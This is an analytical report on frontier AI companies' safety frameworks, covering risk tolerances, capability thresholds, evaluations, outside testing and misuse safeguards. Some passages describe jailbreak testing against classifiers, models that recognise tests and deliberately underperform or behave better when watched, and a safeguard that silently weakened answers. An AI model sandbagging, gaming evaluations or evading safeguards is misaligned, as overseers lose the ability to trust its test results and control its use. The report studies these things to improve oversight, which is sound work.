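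The drawback of a capability threshold is that it treats a gradual rise in danger as a single step. A model that falls just short of OpenAI's hacking threshold of "many hardened critical systems" is nearly as dangerous as one that just meets it, but that threshold triggers safeguards during development only for the second. A company can make the change more gradual by adding lower thresholds with lighter requirements. Anthropic suggests that this may be sensible for automated research, but it hasn't done so.

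Companies can also set capability thresholds for the wrong abilities. Anthropic's first policy required stronger safeguards if a model could copy itself and survive without human help. In October 2024 the company decided that this ability, at the level it had originally chosen, didn't call for those safeguards, and kept it only as a checkpoint that prompts more testing. A risk model would have made the mistake easier to see, because someone would have had to explain how self-copying at that level led to harm.

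A threshold on estimated risk avoids these problems in principle. It includes everything that affects the harm, such as the number of attackers, the state of defences and the company's own safeguards, and it can be compared directly with the tolerance. Google's phrase "additional expected harm" is a step towards such a threshold, though Google attaches no number to it. However, the inputs are uncertain and the company chooses them. In the invented example, managers who wanted to release the model could pick 0.5% instead of 5%, and safeguards that were twelve times too weak would then pass. A company that uses estimated risk should publish its inputs, or show them to an independent reviewer, so that outsiders can check them.

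Thresholds based on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks, leave much less room for interpretation, because anyone applying a rule such as "below 5%" to the same score will reach the same result. xAI's rules are the clearest example. In August 2025 it set a limit of 5% on how often its model answers restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and 50% on how often the model lies in MASK, a test of honesty under pressure.

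Both rules are control indicators, which measure how the model behaves rather than how much harm it could do, so the required behaviour stays the same however capable the model becomes. Even if risk were exactly proportional to the number of answers, the 1-in-20 limit would leave 5% of the added risk. That is twice what the first row of the invented example allows and about 25 times what the last row allows. A model that lied in 49% of the MASK cases would pass the MASK rule.

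Benchmarks also become less useful as models improve. When OpenAI tested Astra's ability to turn known software flaws into working attacks, the model scored 100% on a benchmark called ExploitBench. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that the company was also worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 newer flaws. A threshold based on ExploitBench could not have distinguished Astra from a stronger model. In 2024, Anthropic stopped naming its tests in advance because fixed tests could miss new risks or trigger safeguards too early. It now asks for an argument based on all the evidence, which is more flexible but gives the company more discretion. A workable compromise is to fix the meaning of the threshold in the framework and publish the current tests and pass marks separately, before testing each model.

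### Added risk relative to rivals

Some companies also assess how much risk a model adds when similar models are already available, which Anthropic calls marginal risk analysis. In May 2025, Anthropic promised in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep risks "below acceptable levels". This promise applied regardless of what other companies did. It followed the original policy, which, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, paired each level of capability with the safeguards needed to keep catastrophic risk acceptable.

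Version 3 separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For the most advanced automation of research, for example, Anthropic recommends security strong enough to resist even well-resourced attackers, but doesn't promise to reach that level alone. It argues that if one company stopped to build safeguards while others continued without them, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the company that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research. This is a collective action problem, and a company that ignored it could sacrifice a lot while reducing total risk only slightly.

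But if companies measure added risk against their rivals' models, the total risk can grow large without any company exceeding its tolerance. The company in the invented example tolerates 0.01 added attacks a year. Suppose that it and its rivals measure each new model against the models already on the market, and that each release adds exactly 0.01. After 40 releases, the industry would have added 0.4 attacks a year, as many as the first model would have added without safeguards.

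Anthropic and OpenAI have both added conditions that make the drift harder to hide. If Anthropic judges that the risk from the whole industry is high and justifies going ahead partly on the grounds of marginal risk, it has to explain how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors', how the comparison affected its decision, and what it has done to warn the public and press for regulation. If marginal risk plays a major role in the justification, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the risk other developers have already created.

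OpenAI's condition is stricter in one respect. If OpenAI lowers its requirements because another developer has released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, it promises to keep its own safeguards more protective than that developer's and to share information to prove it. This would prevent a race in which each company matches a less careful competitor, but it would not stop standards from falling, since the least careful developer still determines how far OpenAI can go. Marginal risk can reasonably be one part of a company's decision, provided the company also reports total risk and compares it with a fixed risk tolerance.

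### How far companies have defined a tolerance

No company in the SaferAI study has such a fixed tolerance in usable form. Stelling and colleagues scored all twelve below 25% for defining one. Their standard is fairly lenient because it gives credit for a tolerance expressed in words, such as a scenario the company will not accept. A company could measure harm from cyberattacks in economic damage and harm from biological weapons in deaths. The researchers mostly found terms such as "severe" and "acceptable" with no measurable condition attached.

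OpenAI's risk tolerance is incomplete because it defines how severe a harm must be but not what probability of that harm is acceptable. A reader cannot tell whether the company would accept a one in a hundred chance each year or one in a million. Its test for releasing a model is that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that this phrase could describe adequate safeguards at any level of danger, so it doesn't specify how good the safeguards have to be.

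Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy requires regular Risk Reports that estimate the risk left after safeguards and explain whether the benefits justify it. This requires more explanation than a promise to keep risk acceptable. But weighing risk against benefit sets no upper limit on risk, so the more good a company expects its model to do, the more danger it can justify. This matters because Anthropic expects very large benefits from AI. A limit that no benefit could override would fix the problem, as in aviation, where an airline cannot justify flying a less safe plane by saying its passengers have important business.

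Overall scores for risk analysis, which covers the tolerance and the thresholds derived from it, ranged from 5% for Cohere to 28% for OpenAI, with Meta at 27% and Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI at 21%. The median was 17%. A company that copied its peers' best practice on every point would have scored only 28% on risk analysis, compared with 75% on governance. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can borrow governance practices from other industries but may still have to develop methods of risk analysis for AI. That explains why no company scores well on the difficult parts, such as proving that a pair of thresholds keeps risk below the tolerance, but not the lack of a stated tolerance, because a company can say how much risk it will accept before it knows how to measure it.

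A draft of xAI's framework included capability thresholds, but the final version of August 2025 left them out. In July, after the draft, xAI had released Grok 4, and Stelling and colleagues note that its results on hacking tests exceeded the draft thresholds. If xAI had kept them, it would have had to explain what safeguards it had applied to Grok 4. xAI hasn't published a reason for the removal, so outsiders can't tell whether it was dropping badly chosen thresholds or avoiding that explanation.

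The law may also discourage precise commitments. Under California's SB 53, a large developer can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework, and a violation is easier to prove if the company promised to keep risk below a stated number than if it promised to keep risk "acceptable". The fine is small for companies of this size, but their lawyers may still prefer the vaguer wording.

### The objection from false precision

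Companies have a serious reply to all this. Without an accident record, a figure such as 0.01 a year would imply knowledge that nobody has. Worse, staff might trust the figure and stop looking for dangers that the calculation left out. Anthropic makes a related argument when it says it cannot yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold or which safeguards will then be enough.

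Researchers have tried to produce the numbers anyway. For *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled forecasters to estimate the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that killed more than 100,000 people. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. With strong safeguards on the models and compulsory screening of synthetic DNA orders, it fell back to 0.4%.

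The calculation from the hospital example also works for these figures. The models would add 1.2 percentage points, and the safeguards would remove 1.1 of them, or about 92%. A company with a risk tolerance could determine whether that was enough and whether it could achieve the reduction alone, which it couldn't do with a framework that uses only the word "acceptable". In this case it would need help, because governments would have to require the DNA screening.

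The study's estimates may be unreliable. Most of the experts thought models would take years to match the virologists, but tests suggested that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by the time the study came out. Experts who misjudged when models would gain this ability may also have misjudged its effects. Their estimates are opinions about rare events, with too few past cases to check them against, and the median doesn't show how widely the experts disagreed.

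Work on cyberattacks is more detailed. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Barrett, Murray and colleagues (2025) built nine risk models. For each, they estimated how AI would change the number of attackers, how often they attacked, how likely they were to succeed and how much damage they did. Experts gave estimates linked to scores on two hacking benchmarks, then revised them after seeing one another's answers. The researchers also had language models make estimates as if they were experts. They then ran simulations that drew repeatedly from the range of estimates to show the uncertainty in each result.

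This method has the same weakness as the invented example, because it still relies on judgement to link a benchmark score to real-world success. Using language models as experts makes it easier to get more estimates but adds no new evidence about real attacks. SaferAI, which produced the work, also has an interest in showing that its approach is practical. The method's strength is that it separates the inputs, so a security team that disagrees with one can change it and see whether the conclusion still holds.

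The objection therefore holds for single figures but not for ranges. In the hospital example, suppose analysts can say only that the success rate with the model is between 0.5% and 5%. That range is wide but still enough to reject a safeguard that stops 90% of the added risk, since the residual risk would be between 0.04 and 0.49 attacks a year, above the tolerance of 0.01 even at the low end. A safeguard that stops 99.9% would meet the tolerance across the whole range. The decision depends on the true success rate only for safeguards that stop between 97.5% and 99.8%, and in those cases the company knows it has to estimate that rate more precisely before it releases the model.

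OpenAI already makes estimates of this kind but keeps them private. If they are good enough to guide its own staff, it should address the worry about false precision by publishing them with their ranges and assumptions rather than withholding them. Details that would help an attacker can stay confidential, but the risk tolerance itself contains none, so a company could publish it now.

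## Testing whether a model has reached a threshold

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do things that would lead to severe harm. Staff choose the tests, set the model up to perform as well as it can, run the tests, and let outsiders run their own. Someone then has to decide whether the results put the model over a threshold. That takes a lot of judgement, because most thresholds describe events that nobody can safely stage, such as novices making a pathogen with the model's help.

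### Choosing the tests

Each test should match a step in the risk model where AI could help an attacker. OpenAI's biological tests of GPT-5.5 come fairly close, judging by the evidence sheets that the Future of Life Institute compiled for its July 2026 index. One set of questions covers all five stages of creating a biological threat. Another has three troubleshooting questions on each of 52 laboratory procedures. OpenAI also tested 12 scientists with PhDs, and a score of 36.4% was higher than about 80% of the group's scores.

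In harder tests, aimed at OpenAI's Critical level, the model has to design proteins and DNA sequences. GPT-5.5 beat the human scores on some knowledge tests but missed the passing scores that OpenAI had set in advance for the tasks most relevant to Critical, so OpenAI rated it High. Setting passing scores in advance is good practice because staff who see a model's score first can usually find a reason why it falls short.

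Testing for an uplift threshold also requires comparing the model with existing tools. For its Gemini 3 models, Google had experts design attack scenarios, split them into stages, and compare the models' help at each stage with what people could find on the web.

### Drawing out the model's full ability

A model that refuses a dangerous request gets the same score as a model that can't carry it out. Developers therefore test "helpful-only" versions, which they have not trained to refuse. They also give the model tools, more time to reason and more attempts. These methods, called elicitation, can greatly change a result. For example, a model with a 10% chance of solving a hacking problem on each independent try has a 72% chance of solving it at least once in 12 tries.

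In one of its hacking tests, OpenAI allowed GPT-5.5 up to 12 tries. Anthropic reported how often Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded on a single try on CyberGym, a set of 1,507 tasks involving known software flaws. Anthropic's hacking tests used the default effort setting with extended thinking off, although the model had a separate tool for thinking between steps. An attacker with money can pay for more tries and more effort, so OpenAI's method better reflects the real danger.

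Giving a model longer to reason doesn't always make it perform better. Google tested Gemini 3.1 Pro's hacking ability with and without Deep Think, its extended reasoning mode, and found that the model did significantly worse with the mode on. For the other dangers, the evidence sheets list only Deep Think, so Google may have understated what the model could do in those areas.

Meta ran its most sensitive chemical and biological tests of Muse Spark on an isolated computer cluster without outside tools. It accurately described the results as a lower bound on the model's capabilities, so they can't show that the model is safe.

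Outsiders who test the public version of a model may end up measuring its safeguards. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes how this happened with Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026. When a prompt set off the model's safeguards, Anthropic's own apps passed the prompt to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and recorded the switch in a separate log. Testers who didn't search the logs would have scored Opus 4.8's answers as Fable 5's. Testers who used Fable 5 directly through Anthropic's programming interface got a refusal, which some could have scored as a failure.

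One way to detect weak elicitation is to let the model use more tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write, and see whether its score rises. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested GPT-5.5 on practice networks with limits of 50 million and 100 million tokens. If a model does better with the higher limit, the test with the lower limit understated what the model can do, and the test with the higher limit might have too.

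### Contaminated tests and models that recognise a test

A benchmark is contaminated if the model saw the answers during training. To guard against this, OpenAI uses 350 virology questions that the biosecurity group SecureBio has kept private. It also built new hacking tests for Astra, partly because it was worried about contamination. Meta removed the competitions in one machine-learning benchmark from its training data and cut off internet access during the test. A tester who suspects contamination can write new questions of the same difficulty and see whether the score drops.

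Contamination usually makes a model look more dangerous than it is, so it is one of the less harmful errors, although it can hide a real improvement from one model to the next. A model that recognises a test is a bigger problem, because it might deliberately do badly or behave better than it would in real use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

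Google runs automated checks for deliberate underperformance in every risk area. For AI research and misalignment, its staff also read transcripts for signs that the model detected it was being tested. This only works if the model mentions it in writing. OpenAI instead makes the test look like ordinary work. It uses records of tasks that its own staff gave to earlier coding agents, reruns those tasks with the new model, and simulates the computer tools' responses. The method depends on a convincing simulator, so OpenAI checked its simulator against the original records. OpenAI's internal tests suggested that GPT-5.5 was "slightly more misaligned" than earlier models, with no evidence of severe cases.

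### Expert exercises and uplift trials

Written tests measure practical skill poorly. Uplift trials measure it more directly because researchers randomly assign people to use either the model or only existing tools, then compare how well the two groups do.

Panoplia Laboratories ran such a trial with funding and coordination from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Novices did laboratory work in a simulated biological threat scenario. One group could use language models, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the other had only the internet. Google used preliminary results in its assessment of Gemini 3 Pro because it was unsure how well scores on written tests predicted real-world risk. By then the trial was testing an older model than the one Google was releasing.

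Trials also need a lot of people to rule anything out. Suppose, with invented figures, that 50 novices work with a model and 50 without, and that 20% of the first group succeed compared with 10% of the second. The standard error of the difference is:

√(0.2 × 0.8 ÷ 50 + 0.1 × 0.9 ÷ 50) ≈ 0.07

The 95% confidence interval then runs from a fall of 4 percentage points to a rise of 24, so the model might be useless to novices or might more than triple their chances of success. Halving the interval's width would take about 400 people.

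Anthropic ran two controlled trials on Claude Opus 4.6. One tested whether the model could take the place of an expert creative biologist, and the other asked PhD-level experts to work out the steps for reconstructing a difficult virus. Anthropic ran neither kind of trial on Opus 4.7. No company in the Future of Life Institute's index reported an uplift trial on the model that the institute assessed, and OpenAI had not mentioned a randomised uplift trial since GPT-5.

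Anthropic has since used a cheaper but less conclusive exercise with experts. In November 2026 it released Claude Mythos 5.2, which *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes as the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, offered to approved biology and security organisations. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results from the system card. Experts had 16 hours for a task on either bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, or rare-earth elements. Each task had 16 participants, and 13 in the bacteriophage task and 14 in the rare-earth task thought they couldn't have finished in time without the model. Graders estimated that people working without it would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the submissions, up from 8.4 for the earlier Opus 5.5. But no submission scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model was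 often wrong about which ideas were new and which details mattered.

The 15-day figure is a guess because the results include no comparison group. A few teams working for 16 hours without the model would have provided a measurement. Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 fell short of Anthropic's threshold for new weapons, but asks what number would have crossed it. If a company doesn't publish that number, it can keep describing each new result as a modest improvement.

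### Outside testers

OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 to five organisations before release: Apollo Research (which looks for deception and scheming), SecureBio, the security firm Irregular, and the British and American governments' AI testing bodies. Google used Apollo, Dreadnode and Vaultis to test Gemini 3.1 Pro. Both companies capped usage, and the longest continuous access any tester had was between two and three weeks. That is little time for a team that must first set up its own software and may then find something that needs a new test.

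OpenAI offered testers a helpful-only version of its model. Google turned off the filters that run alongside its model, but the model itself could still refuse requests, so Google's testers may have seen less of what it could do.

Both companies pay some of their testers and say that payment never depends on the findings, but a firm that hopes for another contract still has a reason to soften what it reports. The companies' control over publication is probably a more serious problem. OpenAI's testers need its approval to publish the results of pre-release tests, and both companies have the final say over what their own documents include, so readers can't tell whether a mild summary reflects what the testers found.

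METR had a better arrangement when it studied the pace of research at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks on the work, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. It took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free tokens. Anthropic could remove confidential information from the published study, but METR could disclose that it had done so and whether the findings depended on the removed information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping rival developers. Readers can't check that evidence, but they know it exists. Other companies could easily let evaluators disclose removals in the same way.

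### Why companies can't rule a capability out

One success on a realistic task shows that a model has an ability, but a failure shows only that it failed in that setup. OpenAI ran GPT-5.5 16 times on each of its practice networks. A model that failed all 16 runs could still have a true success rate of up to 17%, because a model with that rate would fail 16 times in a row about one time in 20. About 300 straight failures would lower that limit to 1%. The larger doubt is whether a better-prepared tester would have got the model to succeed, and more runs wouldn't resolve it.

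Companies have mostly dealt with this by using tests that are easier than the real task. If a model can't answer questions about growing a virus, it probably can't guide a novice through growing one. But if it can answer them, that doesn't prove it could guide anyone. Researchers call a test saturated when a much stronger model would get almost the same score. For example, Claude Opus 4.7 solved 96% of a set of 35 hacking challenges on the first try, which leaves little room for a higher score.

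When developers can't rule out that a model has a dangerous ability, they tend to say so and apply safeguards as a precaution. Anthropic did this in May 2025, according to a summary of its *System card* for Claude Opus 4. It reached a similar position with Opus 4.7, when it found it hard to be confident whether the model had reached the threshold for known weapons. Meta couldn't rule out that Muse Spark would contribute substantially to a chemical or biological attack, so it rated the model "high risk" before safeguards and "moderate or lower" after them.

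This is a sound response where the company already has suitable safeguards. Higher thresholds require stronger and more expensive safeguards, and companies are more inclined to argue that a model falls short of them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, treats the model as able to help with known weapons but not new ones, because it shared several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying in an earlier model. Those weaknesses are evidence that the model falls short, but skilled users might learn to work around them.

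Whether a model has reached a threshold also depends on how the threshold is worded. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's threshold for new weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" dangerous groups. Since the May revision, the AI must be able to "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. In its August risk report, Anthropic accepted that its models may give such groups significant uplift but concluded that they don't meet the new threshold. Under the old wording, it might have had to treat the threshold as crossed.

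### Measuring how much research AI does

Saturation has caused the most trouble in tests for automated AI research. For Opus 4.7, Anthropic based its decision on the trend in a combined index of benchmark scores and on the judgement of its Responsible Scaling Officer, rather than on task-based tests.

A more direct approach is to examine the work a model does inside the company. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reported the figure in September. The estimate describes real projects, which no benchmark does. But Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings behind it, and people still supervised the work that Claude led. A company could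 check such a figure by having researchers rate a random sample of the work without seeing the model's ratings.

The share of work that Claude leads is also a poor measure of how much it speeds up research. If 26% of the work took no time and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go only 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). The true effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with work that people lead, or smaller, if Claude leads projects that people would otherwise have skipped.

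Anthropic's threshold depends on the speed-up from AI, which the public version of its August report put at less than twofold. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the private version was less certain. Its central estimate was just below twofold, and it called an overall speed-up of more than twofold "plausible". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97 times.

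In an analysis published on 5 November, METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. Much of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers, so the pace on messier work may differ.

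If AI accounts for exactly 80% of the extra 0.9, it contributes 0.72, which alone would give a pace of about 1.7. The same calculation for the two ends of the confidence interval gives 1.4 and 2.4. A threshold of two falls inside that range, so the data don't settle whether Anthropic crossed it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR similarly thought it plausible that the models Anthropic had in mid-July had already crossed the early warning threshold, though it agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low.

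Part of the disagreement is about how much higher staff productivity speeds up overall progress. Anthropic had earlier estimated that doubling progress would require a productivity gain from AI roughly ten times as large as the one it had observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that speeding up researchers' labour about fivefold would be enough. If the observed gain really was fourfold, the threshold is far away under the first estimate and very close under the second. Neither side has measured the relationship directly.

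Days after METR's study, Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 hadn't crossed the threshold either, and Mowshowitz objected. The objection is reasonable, because Anthropic treats "cannot rule it out" as grounds for precautions with known biological weapons and hasn't explained why it should treat the same degree of doubt differently here.

### How the developers compare

The table shows what each company had disclosed about one of its models by 3 June 2026. The last column shows whether outside testers finished before or after broad use inside the company.

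| Company and model | Dangers tested | Elicitation disclosed | Uplift trial | Outside testers before release | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | Weapons, hacking, AI research, misalignment, manipulation | Extra reasoning, tools, helpful-only version | Only on Opus 4.6 | UK AI Security Institute | Not stated |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Weapons, hacking, AI research, misalignment | Repeated tries, tools, versions with fewer refusals | None mentioned since GPT-5 | Five organisations, plus individual hacking experts | After |
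| Google, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Weapons, hacking, AI research, misalignment, manipulation | Extra reasoning, tools, longer conversations | Only on Gemini 2.5 Pro | Three organisations | Not stated |
| Meta, Muse Spark | Weapons, hacking, AI research, misalignment | Repeated tries, tools, helpful-only version | None | Eight organisations, some as advisers | Before |
| xAI, Grok 4.1 | Weapons, hacking, deception | Version without safeguards | None | Not stated | Not stated |
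| Z.ai, GLM-5 | None reported as a risk assessment | None | None | None | Not applicable |
| DeepSeek V4, Qwen 3.5 Max (Alibaba) and Mistral Large 3 | None reported | None | None | None reported | Not applicable |

The index's reviewers gave Anthropic, OpenAI and Google C+ for risk assessment, Meta D+, xAI D− and the other four companies F. Two reviewers thought OpenAI covered the broadest range of risks, although Anthropic and Google tested for manipulation and OpenAI didn't. OpenAI ran more tests for each danger and used a wider variety of outside testers. xAI reported scores without assigning Grok 4.1 a level of risk, so readers can't tell what the scores meant for its release.

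The evidence sheets record no independent review of any company's own safety evaluations. This is slightly unfair to Anthropic, because METR had reviewed the automated research section of Anthropic's February risk report, though that review covered only one danger. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the reviewers saw five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version and got answers to more than two dozen questions.

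Two of the companies with an F have since done more. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3 in August after finding that the model was highly capable at hacking, so it must have run some tests. DeepSeek's December policy requires an assessment of residual risk before it releases the weights of its strongest models, though the policy alone doesn't show that the company has tested any.

The index's summary lists only OpenAI as disclosing when outside testing happened relative to internal use, but the evidence sheets also include Meta's answer. Meta's order is safer, because a model can do damage inside the company while outsiders are still testing it. The order also matters for models that a company may not release for months. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reported that in August Anthropic disclosed an unreleased model, "Model 2", that was more capable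 than Mythos 5, a close relative of its public models. Anthropic does its own review before deploying models internally. METR saw performance data for unreleased models but didn't have unrestricted access to the models themselves. A company that schedules outside tests around the release date could use a model like this for months before any outsider tests it.

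## Safeguards against misuse and theft of the model

When a model reaches a capability threshold, or its developer can't rule that out, the developer has to bring the risk back down. To prevent misuse, companies use several layers of safeguards, so that someone who gets past one still has to get past the others. Most of these safeguards run on the company's own servers and don't work once somebody else has a copy of the model, so the company also has to protect the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.

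### The layers and what they cost legitimate users

Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, such as those for help making a nerve agent. Refusal training stops much casual misuse and is the only one of these safeguards that is part of the model itself. But the model has only the information in the conversation, so it may help a criminal who claims to be a researcher and refuse to help a real researcher. Users can also get around the training by wording a request in an unusual way, which is one kind of jailbreak.

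Classifiers add a separate check. These are smaller AI systems that read the user's requests and the model's answers and block anything that looks dangerous. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests to its Fable 5 model into four groups:

- Prohibited: work that helps attackers far more than defenders, such as writing ransomware. Anthropic wants the classifiers to block all of it.
- High-risk dual use: work that security professionals do every day but that closely resembles an attack, such as breaking into a client's network to test it. Anthropic blocks this too, until it has better ways to limit access to people it can trust.
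- Low-risk dual use: work that mostly helps defenders, such as scanning public systems. Anthropic allows much of this but still blocks a large share.
- Benign: work such as debugging and installing patches. The classifiers sometimes block this by mistake.

Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, because a classifier that passes only what looks clearly safe will miss fewer dangerous ones. It calls this a safety margin. Suppose, with invented figures, that a service gets a million requests a day and 100 of them are harmful. A classifier that catches 99% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of the others will block 99 harmful requests and about 10,000 harmless ones. If widening the margin raises those rates to 99.9% and 5%, the classifier will stop about one more harmful request a day and block about 40,000 more harmless ones. That may be worthwhile if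 the extra harmful request could lead to a pandemic, but not if it could only deface a website.

Classifiers also disrupt some users' work more than others'. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, its classifiers triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but they caught most requests about biology and chemistry, so a biologist could hardly use the model for work while a programmer might never notice them. Passing blocked requests to Opus 4.8, and telling the user, reduces the disruption because a weaker model's answer is more useful than a refusal.

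To avoid speeding up rival AI developers, Anthropic originally released Fable 5 with a safeguard that would make it less effective at some work on building advanced models, without telling the user. Willison (2026), a programmer and blogger, quoted Anthropic's estimate that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic and thought it was the first time the company had announced a silent intervention. By 11 June, Anthropic had changed the safeguard so that these requests also went to an Opus model. This was a clear improvement, because users who don't know about a safeguard can't tell a deliberately weakened answer from an ordinary mistake, or complain when the safeguard is wrongly applied.

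Account checks provide information that a classifier doesn't have. A hospital's security team and a criminal gang might send the same request, and only their identities would distinguish them. Anthropic therefore offers versions of its models with fewer restrictions to security teams and life scientists who apply and pass its checks. Applying takes time, and some applicants can't get access. In September, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* stated that Mythos 5.1, the less restricted version of Fable 5.1, was available only to a set of organisations in the United States. Vetting also creates a new weakness, since anyone who steals a vetted user's login can use the less restricted model.

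In a staged release, a company starts with a few users and adds more as it learns how people use the model and improves its safeguards. Defenders can use the delay to fix their software before attackers get the same tool. Everyone outside the first group has to wait, including small organisations that may need the help most.

Several layers of safeguards protect better than one only if they fail for different reasons. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a model refuses 90% of harmful requests and a classifier catches 95%. If the two fail independently, 0.5% of harmful requests get through. If every request that gets past the classifier also gets past the model, 5% get through, ten times as many. A company therefore has to test the whole system, because it can't safely multiply the failure rates of the parts.

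### How companies test the layers

Before releasing Fable 5, Anthropic tested its cybersecurity safeguards through a bug bounty, which pays outsiders who find weaknesses, and through tests by an outside partner. According to SC Media, bug bounty participants made about 100,000 attempts over roughly 1,000 hours. They found two jailbreaks that worked for a specific task, but no universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of harmful behaviour. The outside partner sent Fable 5 direct requests for help with attacks, some using 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and the model complied with none of them.

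Anthropic also had an automated attacker try to get help with short hacking tasks across 400 turns of conversation, backtracking and retrying whenever the safeguards blocked it. The attacks succeeded 5.4% of the time against Fable 5, compared with 56.6% against Opus 4.8. If each conversation had an independent 5.4% chance of success, an attacker would need about 13 conversations, or up to 5,200 turns, for an even chance of succeeding once. That much activity leaves records that monitoring staff can find. Anthropic thinks preventing all jailbreaks is probably impossible, so its stated aim is to make them slow and costly enough to detect before anyone uses them at scale.

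The tasks in this test were mostly simple. Anthropic had seen no successful jailbreaks on more realistic tasks, which is encouraging, but the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief first round of testing. A few skilled testers can therefore reveal more than a huge number of attempts by a mixed crowd. A company that reports the number of attempts should also report who made them, how much time and access they had, and how far the best of them got.

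Public claims of successful jailbreaks are also hard to judge. After Fable 5 launched, a researcher claimed to have jailbroken it. Anthropic replied, according to SecurityWeek journalist Kovacs, that some of the outputs hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the others contained only general information already public. This is plausible, since a weaker model answers many blocked requests, but Anthropic was judging its own safeguards. An outside body with access to the logs could settle such disputes more convincingly.

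### Anthropic's releases of Mythos Preview and Fable 5

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable hacking model at the time, and limited access to partners in its Project Glasswing programme. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* describes the first partners as a few major technology companies. They were to use the model to find and fix flaws in important software. Anthropic later extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in more than fifteen countries.

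Sceptics suspected that Anthropic was exaggerating the danger. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* found a significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. In June, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and distinguished the ability to find software flaws from the ability to write working exploits for them.

The evidence on exploits was strong. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index and put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some sceptics saw little difference between the two models because they looked at an earlier version of Mythos Preview or at benchmarks both models had nearly solved.

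The evidence on finding flaws was weaker. At 21 notable organisations, the number of publicly recorded serious flaws was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing included up to $100 million in credits for using Mythos Preview, so some of the rise may reflect more spending on searching for flaws. In curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's main advantages were fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws mattered.

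On this evidence, the restricted release was justified. Attackers need exploits, so a large jump in the ability to write them gave defenders good reason to want a head start. That head start might last about seven months, the estimated time for other developers' models to reach the same level if the trend continued. But Anthropic's main safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, has no threshold for cyberattacks, so it didn't require the restriction and wouldn't require the company to do the same again.

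Nine weeks later, on 9 June, Anthropic released the next model in two forms. Fable 5 was for the general public and had the new classifiers. Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards removed, was for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). In April, Anthropic had hoped to release this level of ability widely once its safeguards could "reliably prevent misuse". It didn't set a numerical threshold for that condition, so outsiders could see that the safeguards had improved but couldn't check whether they met a standard set in advance.

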